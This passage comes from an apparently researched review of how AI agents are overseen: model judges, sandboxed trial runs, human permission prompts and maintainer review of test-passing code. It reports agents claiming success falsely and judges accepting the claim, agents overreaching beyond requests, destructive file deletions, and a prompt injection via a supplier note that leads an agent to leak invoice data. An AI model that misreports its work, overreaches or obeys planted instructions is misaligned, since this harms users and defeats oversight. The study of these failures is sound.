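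The test was run in April 2026, and both the judge and its instructions have changed since. Repeating it with the current version would take few resources and would show whether the stricter reading of consent separates the two groups.

### Judging effects instead of commands

Sometimes the user's intent is clear, but the judge can't predict what the command will do. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on how each project is set up. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shall We Approve?* that in such cases the judge needs better evidence more than stricter instructions.

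The system runs the command in an isolated container with no network access. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and whether the command tried to connect to anything. The judge then receives the user's request and a short report of these effects. If the judge approves the command, the system keeps the result. If the judge blocks it, the system restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

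One test paired every harmful task with a harmless one that had the same request and command. A judge that saw only the conversation blocked well over half of the harmless tasks. When it also saw the report, it blocked about one in a hundred of them and let less harm through. A typical decision took about three seconds either way.

The method depends on being able to undo the trial run. Changes to files in a container are easy to undo, but a sent email or a card refund is impossible to undo, so the method would help a coding agent much more than the shop's agent.

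### Grading finished runs

A model that grades an agent's run can use the whole trace, and researchers can compare its verdicts with those of people who have studied the same trace. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AgentRewardBench* for 1,302 runs by web agents. Six web-agent experts judged whether each run had succeeded, whether it had caused side effects and whether the agent had repeated actions without making progress. Where two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

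The researchers then tested 12 model judges. Of the runs that the most precise judge passed, only 69.8% had really succeeded, compared with 83.8% for the fixed rules that came with the tasks. But the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that really succeeded, while the judge passed 83.1%. Supporters of model review call rules brittle because they miss successes in this way. For example, one rule, written to match the answer "Acadia National Park", rejected a full sentence that named the park.

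The judges' mistakes often came from relying on the agent's account. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge's explanation described it as purchased. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this. These cases support Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from its own judge.

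Giving the judge its own tools is another way to make it less dependent on the agent's account of its work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a review, cites a 2024 study in which agent judges agreed with experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for judges that were only prompted. The agent judges also cut evaluation time from 86 hours to two. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026) works this way, opening the files the agent produced, looking at images one at a time and going back to suspicious parts of the trace.

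### A stricter judge for computer-use agents

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe the most carefully documented recent judge, Microsoft's Universal Verifier. It grades agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A long run can produce hundreds of screenshots, and the decisive one may be anywhere among them. The verifier works roughly as follows:

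1. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did.
2. It scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each.
3. It extracts evidence from those screenshots and scores the criteria, trusting the screenshots over the agent's claims.
4. It searches separately for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the basket.
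5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

To test it on new cases, the researchers paid outside annotators to label 106 runs.

| Judge | Underlying model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Agreement with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
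| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

Running the two older judges on a newer model made them stricter, but they still missed over a quarter of the failures. The rest of the improvement came from the verifier's design.

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters here because most of the runs failed. The published rates imply that only about 18 of the 106 succeeded, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have been right 83% of the time. The Universal Verifier agreed with people on 88% of runs. Two judges with the same mix of verdicts would agree on about 70% by chance, so the corrected agreement is (0.88 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.6. The annotators' agreement with one another was between 0.53 and 0.57, so the verifier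 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

That is a fair standard, but it doesn't make the verifier's approval safe to rely on. The verifier passed about 12 of the 18 successful runs and about 7 of the 88 failed ones. Its miss rate was only 8%, but because of the base-rate problem, more than a third of the runs it passed had failed, according to the annotators. On another set of 140 runs, where more than half succeeded, the miss rate was 1% and nearly every run it passed had succeeded. But the developers had used that set while designing the verifier, so the 8% is the better guide.

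Some of the disagreements may have been the annotators' mistakes. When they saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Either the verifier had found faults they had missed, or they deferred to a confident explanation. Asking new annotators to check only the disputed points, without telling them who had raised them, would show which explanation is right.

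### How far the results carry over

Other 2026 studies show that a judge's accuracy varies with the runs it grades. The best result comes from *CUA-Universe* (2026), which covers agents working in 16 computer applications. Three annotators rescored 480 runs that the judge had accepted, without knowing its verdicts. They found 475 complete successes, five partial successes and no failures. Agreement between the judge and people was 97.0% when weighted to reflect all the runs.

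*OSReward* (2026) is much less favourable. It tested 27 models as judges of computer-use runs and found that they often accepted failed runs when the agent declared the task complete. They made this mistake far more often than they rejected successful runs. But in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which reran part of Lù and colleagues' benchmark with newer models, the judges that wrote out their verdicts were too strict. They passed only 35% to 65% of the successful runs, though 77% to 89% of the runs they passed had succeeded.

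Newer judges are not consistently lenient or harsh, and a judge's error rates on one kind of work may not hold for another. A team that wants a model to grade its agent would first need to label a few hundred of its own runs to measure the judge's error rates on them.

Side effects remain the hardest thing to grade. One small judge in Lù and colleagues' study was right only about 7% of the time when it reported a side effect. The newer judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* still scored only 27% to 34% on a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found, although only 19 runs in that test had side effects. This is a serious limitation because the main argument for automated review is that it catches overreach. An agent that completes the task but also does something the user didn't ask for looks successful, and a judge that concentrates on the task may never check the extra action.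 The Universal Verifier searches for side effects separately, which seems a sensible response.

### Criteria that experts write and models apply

Criteria that experts write once for others to apply can also guide a model judge. In *Xpertbench* (2026), each task has 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints, and the judge receives experts' assessments as examples. The usual score is points earned divided by points available.

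For the refund of order 1042, the shop might award two points for finding the right order, four for refunding $40, two for emailing the customer and two for stating the correct waiting time. An agent that does everything else right but wrongly promises the money by Friday would score 8 out of 10. Rosset and colleagues count 0.8 as good execution in their labels, so this run would pass even though it misinformed the customer. This is one reason to check separately whether the task is done, as their verifier does. The shop could also make some criteria compulsory.

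Good criteria are hard to write, and Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their verifier's improvement to them. Models that write their own criteria tend to add requirements nobody stated, such as an apology in an email. If they write the criteria after seeing the run, they tailor them to what the agent did. Criteria can also overlap, so that an agent loses points on every later criterion for one wrong order number. Some criteria should apply only in certain circumstances. For example, an agent whose refund went through shouldn't lose points under "offer a replacement if the refund fails".

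Models apply fixed criteria fairly well. Three psychologists and a model judge scored the same 100 traces for *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) and gave identical scores on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When they disagreed, the model most often gave full marks where the psychologists gave half. In *LexRubric* (2026), which covers open-ended legal tasks, a model agreed with three legal experts on about 79% of items, with a kappa of 0.59. Each expert cost about $1.50 per answer. Using three is affordable for the study's 50 answers but would cost $4.5 million for a million answers.

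Agreement is lower in law, perhaps because the criteria leave more to judgement. Having a model rewrite the criteria that cause disagreement among several judges may not fix this. Han and Kim (2026) tried it on a set of text summaries in *Agreement Without Alignment*. The judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. Agreement among judges, like agreement among crowd workers, is therefore a poor substitute for checking them against experts.

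*VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) uses human labels more directly. It divides a task among several small agents, and people write criteria for each one. A model scores each agent's output against those criteria, and a separate program, trained on people's verdicts, decides whether the output passes. The program also takes into account the agent's uncertainty and where its step falls in the plan. Training on people's verdicts can therefore correct for a scoring model that is always too generous on one criterion.

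Designing the judge may also require experts. A Microsoft researcher developed the Universal Verifier over three weeks and 32 experiments. Rosset and colleagues then had an AI agent try the same job, starting from blank instructions. In about a day it reached 70% of the expert's result, but it made small, cautious changes and missed the structural ideas that had helped most. When it started from the expert's finished version, the agent improved that version.

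## Do people catch an agent's mistakes when asked to approve them?

Automated checks such as auto mode and Utah's renewal system pass some decisions to a person. This helps only if the person notices a bad action when asked about it. In 2026, several research groups tested this by planting bad actions or faulty work in what people were reviewing. In most of these studies, people caught between a seventh and three quarters of the planted problems, so the circumstances of the review evidently matter a lot.

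People miss bad actions for at least two reasons. One is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer prompt after prompt. Anthropic describes this among users of its coding agent. The other is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check it too little. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Asking people less often should reduce fatigue, but someone who trusts the agent too much may still approve the first bad action.

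### One dangerous command per session

The largest study preceded Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor would measure. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Auto mode's model judge evaluated the same 1,053 commands.

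| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, so having a person answer every prompt as well would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%), a gain of 0.6 percentage points.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and some may have been careless from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because about five in six testers who saw the command early still missed it.

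Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the project. Developers whose own work is at risk would presumably check more carefully. Anthropic did not report false-alarm rates for this study, but excessive blocking is unlikely to explain auto mode's result, since the company had measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on real tool calls in March.

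Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI tools, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also noted that auto mode let through 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files. It seems reasonable to ask for independent confirmation of the approval results too. The 75-point gap would probably hold up, but the 13.6% figure may be an underestimate for developers working on their own code.

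### Overreach that the user may want

People did much better in Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study from the same month. Yan recruited 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's stated goals required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach.

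Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

| Who decides | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and asks the user about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user writes rules in advance: allow, ask or never | about 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People achieved these rates while still letting through 94% of the required actions when they had to approve every action. When the model screened actions first, 97% of the required actions ran.

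The screening model had flagged all seven overreaching actions, so each one that ran in that group did so because the model referred it to a person who approved it. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all of the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions. Asking the user let most of those required actions run, along with 46% of the overreach.

Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, which sent most decisions back to them later. They then approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Some difference was to be expected, since people who wrote a "never" rule did not see prompts for the actions it blocked. But even when those blocked actions are counted, 60% of the overreach ran. It isn't clear why, though perhaps people who had just written rules felt that they had already dealt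 with the risky part. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a permission system works.

Not all of these approvals should count as mistakes. Among people asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport, unasked, to confirm their flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Someone about to leave for the airport may be glad of the call, and a user who reads the request and says yes has authorised it. Excluding the airport call, the same people blocked 68% of the assistant's overreaching actions. About a third let it read private messages, and about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet. It is harder to believe that all of them wanted what they approved in those cases.

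### Why one group blocked 60% and the other 14%

The Anthropic and Yan studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed to the results. Some differences should have helped Anthropic's testers. The commands they were asked to approve were clearly dangerous, while the agent's overreach in Yan's study was often mild and sometimes welcome. Since Anthropic's testers still did far worse, the differences that worked against them must have had a large effect.

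The frequency of bad actions probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results. In Yan's study, seven of 18 actions were overreach, so refusing was routine. Anthropic's testers might approve dozens of harmless commands before a dangerous one appeared. Yan's participants had also already answered eight questions about their permission preferences, which drew their attention to permissions. Supervising the assistant was their only task, whereas each prompt interrupted the testers' coding.

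The prompts also differed. Yan described every action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, whereas a developer has to work out what a shell command will do, and sometimes can't. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the contents of an approval prompt matter. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file's name looks normal. Only the earlier steps show that the file contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

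They recruited 80 volunteers, assigned 20 to each of four displays, and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
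| The same facts, with related steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Better evidence helped, although the last improvement, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance. Reviewers in the first row approved over half of the unsafe requests even though half of all requests were unsafe, so frequent bad actions aren't enough to keep people accurate.

The fuller displays also took about twice as long to review and led people to refuse more safe requests. If the best display's rates held for 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, reviewers would stop seven or eight of the dangerous actions, refuse about 1,400 harmless ones and spend 92 hours on the reviews. The rates would not hold in practice, because hardly anyone stays alert through thousands of harmless requests. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare,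 and recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

### When people have several minutes to look

All these decisions took seconds. Other researchers gave people finished work and more time, which is closer to what supporters of expert review have in mind.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning the code passed the supplied tests but broke a requirement. For example, a program that totaled a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

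Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The researchers traced where the others went wrong:

- In 65 tasks, the participant did some checking beyond the required tests.
- In 40, the checking concerned a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, it produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, the participant recognised the defect.
- In 26, the participant then fixed it. (Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.)

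Most of the people who missed the defect had tried to check the code, but they reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither was likely to expose the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, the participant's confidence in the solution was 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

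Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The 57% figure is rough because there were only seven advanced programmers, but the pattern supports the view that people need the skill to do a task in order to check it. The results also show that skilled people can miss a large share of defects even with several minutes per task.

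Participants improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. A visible failure may also have made them briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to that last figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the pattern holds up, an agent's mistakes are most likely to get through after a long run of good work.

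#### Displays that make review faster

Reviewers might catch more mistakes if they had a better view of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this at Microsoft in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies with 12 people each. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its user a trace of text and screenshots.

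The first study examined the existing trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. People described the trace as long and repetitive.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so task difficulty may explain part of this gap. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart hides errors such as a wrong date or a made-up price, which can occur even when the sequence of steps is sensible.

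The third study tested a new display that linked the checklist to highlighted passages in the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display, and half of the answers were wrong. They took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display, down from 271 with the ordinary trace. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new display, compared with 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary trace.

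The published averages imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from accepting two more good answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. With 12 participants, these figures are imprecise. But a display that makes reviewers faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors could easily make things worse, because a company might cut review time because of it.

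#### When nobody suggests that anything is wrong

People in these studies knew their job was to judge the agent's work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead gave 303 participants ordinary tasks, such as choosing the best candidate for a job, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6% of the participants noticed anything wrong.

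Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. The study tested whether people became suspicious more than whether they approved mistakes, and the attacks were designed to be hard to notice. Still, it suggests that expertise in a field doesn't automatically make someone suspicious of a tool. Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and made the problem easy to verify.

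### What people do outside the laboratory

A high approval rate is weak evidence that people approve without reading. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported in March. If only 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all actions. At that rate, users who reject 3% are turning down many more actions than the dangerous ones, probably because they want the work done differently.

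The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, since plans are written to be read and arrive much less often. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, and users may reject many plans just because they had something else in mind. The figure still shows that people are willing to say no when they understand what they are approving.

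By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Comparing auto mode with a person who reads every prompt therefore makes manual approval look better than it is, since many people would not be reading any prompts.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only data from users who had agreed to share it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

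The percentages in this comparison cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs across all sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 5% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.12% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look worse. Auto mode's flag rate could be higher because the systems also flagged attempts that auto mode had blocked. Users also choose their own mode, and those working on live systems may prefer manual approval. Publishing the share of sessions flagged in each mode would allow a comparison across all sessions, but it wouldn't correct for differences between the users who choose each mode.

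*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, all published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 confirmed harm, and the rest covered demonstrated attacks or described flaws that could lead to harm. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because a shell reads "~" as a shortcut for that directory.

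The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do (some reports involved both). So in most of these cases, nobody read a prompt. Approval fatigue was still partly to blame, since Zhong and colleagues attribute the setting to people wanting to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. We can't tell from the reports how often prompts work, because people don't post complaints about damage that a prompt prevented.

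There is also some field evidence on slower review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes in open-source projects during 2025. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, their approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

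Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during the period. Better code would also explain the drop in comments, since reviewers have less to say about changes that need no work. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the later approvals led to more bugs. The reviewers were still far from approving everything.

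### Quick approval is different from expert review

These results count against permission prompts, but they are much weaker evidence about expert review. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action when they approved all of them, and Hossain's volunteers took less than a minute. Anthropic's testers were trying to do something else. Supporters of expert review defend a different practice, in which someone who knows the work and is responsible for the result takes the time to examine it. None of these studies compared that practice with an automated check on the same cases.

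The closest evidence is mixed. More skilled programmers did substantially better in *Looks Fine to Me*, but the advanced programmers still missed more than 40% of the silent defects, and they were working on short exercises with nothing at stake. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 professional developers. About half said that problems in plausible-looking code were hard to spot, and only 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging.

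Experts may not always have time to check an agent's actions carefully. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people watched an agent depended on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, time and fatigue. A senior engineer who approves 60 commands between meetings is giving quick approval, even if the company's policy describes it as expert review.

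A permission prompt can still be useful for letting users say what they want. Only Yan's participants could decide whether the airport call was worth making. But the prompt looks like weak protection against a rare and dangerous command. A company that relies on one should not assume it catches most dangerous actions unless it has measured this.

### An experiment with planted mistakes

The best way to settle the question would be to plant mistakes in real work. Developers at several companies would use an agent on their own projects for a few weeks. Researchers would randomly assign some of them to approve actions through ordinary permission prompts. For the others, a colleague who knows the code would review the same kinds of action, with the full trace and enough time to read it. Researchers would also randomly vary how often bad actions appeared, from perhaps one in 20 to one in 500.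 A model judge would assess every action as well, without affecting what the reviewers saw.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a safe way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes, which it calls habituation testing. The reviewer receives a proposal with an important error, and software stops it from taking effect even if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers shouldn't learn their results until the end of the test, because feedback seems to make people more alert, as it did in *Looks Fine to Me*.

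The rare condition would need many participants. If one action in 500 is bad, testing 100 bad actions takes 50,000 decisions, or 100 developers each answering 100 prompts a day for a working week. If the true catch rate were 50%, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, which is enough to distinguish Anthropic's 14% from Yan's 60%. Reaching 100 bad actions would take longer with careful review, so the researchers might have to settle for fewer.

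The results would be much more informative if independent experts checked a sample of the refused actions to find out how many were harmless, and if some participants, right after approving a planted action, were asked to describe it and say whether they wanted it. Their answers would separate people who changed their minds about the task from people who never read the request.

If careful reviewers caught most of the planted actions even when only one action in 500 was planted, the problem would be the permission prompts, and companies would have good reason to pay for proper review of their riskiest actions. If even careful reviewers approved most of the planted actions, human approval would be a weak safeguard against rare mistakes, however skilled the reviewer.

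## Does work that passes an automated check meet the expert's standard?

The engineer who knew about flash sales would have rejected the shop's saved pages even though every automated test passed. If such cases are rare, a company can rely on tests alone and use its experts for other work. Software projects are a good place to measure this, because many have both automated tests and maintainers who decide whether to merge a change into the main code.

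### Four maintainers and 296 AI-written changes

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published the most direct comparison so far, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.) The paper used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Tests that the agent can't see then check whether its change works.

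METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems, including 265 that had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which changes came from people. It asked them to review as they normally would, but not to reject a change for lacking tests of its own.

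The published averages imply roughly these rates, counting every AI change that failed the tests as refused:

| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge | Adjusted (divided by 0.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written changes | 58% | 23% | 34% |
| Human-written changes | 100% | 68% | 100% |

METR's main result is a 24-percentage-point gap between the test score and the adjusted merge rate. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. Calculated from the averages, the share refused is about 60% before the adjustment and 40% after it.

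The maintainers refused changes that had passed for three main reasons: the change didn't fix the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or it was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers refused most of its extra passing changes for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

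The difference goes beyond style preferences. Maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge. They judged about 85% of the human changes to be at least 80% of the way there, compared with about 60% of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, the difference between them may be due as much to the reviewer as to the project.

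### Why the maintainers refused a third of the human changes

Someone at the same project had already approved each of the 47 human-written changes, but METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of them. On average, the reviewers rated these changes 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement seems to be about final details.

METR's adjustment is meant to correct for maintainers refusing good changes. If they refuse 32% of them, an agent whose work was as good as the human work would score 68%, and dividing by 0.68 turns that into 100%. But the correction assumes maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept one bad change in ten, about 52% of the passing AI changes were good, compared with 59% under METR's assumption.

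The 68% is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would still leave a gap of 16 to 30 points. METR's margin of error does not include this sampling error.

METR was right to hide the source of each change from its reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how likely they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed a project's automated checks. For changes that only add tests, 79.5% were likely to accept a human's work and 61.5% an AI's. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), some maintainers closed changes on principle or just because they looked AI-written, and most gave no reason. Refusals in ordinary projects therefore mix judgements of quality with objections to AI. METR's reviewers may still have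 recognised some AI-written code by its style.

A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that the work is good either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen succeeded, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that people merged 73.5% of agents' changes, and that many of the merged ones introduced new code-quality warnings.

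The expert's standard may also be changing. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), reviewers in June 2026 left 1.82 comments per thousand lines on changes not marked as AI-written, 46% of the level in early 2024. They left 1.44 on changes marked as AI-written. As in the study by Yu and colleagues, either better code or less careful reading could explain the drop.

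### Evidence from 2026 models

The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Each model had a single attempt, whereas people usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. The problems were old, and the reviewers couldn't run the projects' live tests. METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write mergeable code.

METR's *Notes*, a running list of its shorter studies, included no repeat with newer models as of mid-November 2026. METR has published one related result, in which six models worked on a public project to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be added to the project. That is one person's estimate about ideas, so it can't replace a blind review of finished code.

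Better evidence on newer models comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*. They took 4,487 changes that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks, written by models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, and looked for requirements that the tests had missed:

1. An AI agent splits the task description into separate requirements.
2. It examines the change for requirements it may break, and writes a test for each suspected fault.
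3. It keeps a test only if the reference solution, a fix accepted as correct, passes it.
4. A second agent discards any test of something the task didn't ask for.
5. A change that fails a remaining test counts as wrong.

By this standard, 34.4% of the passing changes were wrong. The rate was 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though its tests were handwritten to avoid such gaps. DeepSWE supplied most of the changes, and the combined rate on the other four benchmarks was 18.6%. All these figures depend on how AI models interpreted each task's requirements.

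On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack found that only 7.6% of the passing changes were wrong, far below the share that METR's maintainers rejected on the same benchmark. Newer models may write better code, which would explain some of the gap. But TestJack also counts only broken requirements, while maintainers can reject working code that is badly written. The comparison suggests that many of the maintainers' objections were about things that weren't in the task description, as supporters of expert review would expect.

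### Graders that accept wrong work or reject right work

A test can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that reject working code. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, which the task description didn't mention.

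Three experts had independently checked every problem before it entered the benchmark in 2024. The later reviewers had an advantage in finding flaws, because OpenAI sent them problems that a model kept failing. Still, the 82 flawed problems they found make up 16% of the benchmark, even if the 362 problems they didn't review have no flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their published fixes, so models sometimes passed from memory.

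OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200. They differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Experts therefore disagree about the tests as well as the code. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that one round of human review can't keep a benchmark sound over its lifetime.

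Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, audited graders by giving them work whose quality was already known. For example, they removed a step from a correct solution or changed one value slightly, then checked whether the grader noticed.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Faults confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 24 can't tell from the database whether the agent did anything; 33 others accept work with a small error |
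| Agents' Last Exam (data analysis and other professional work) | 82 | 27 accept wrong work or reject right work |
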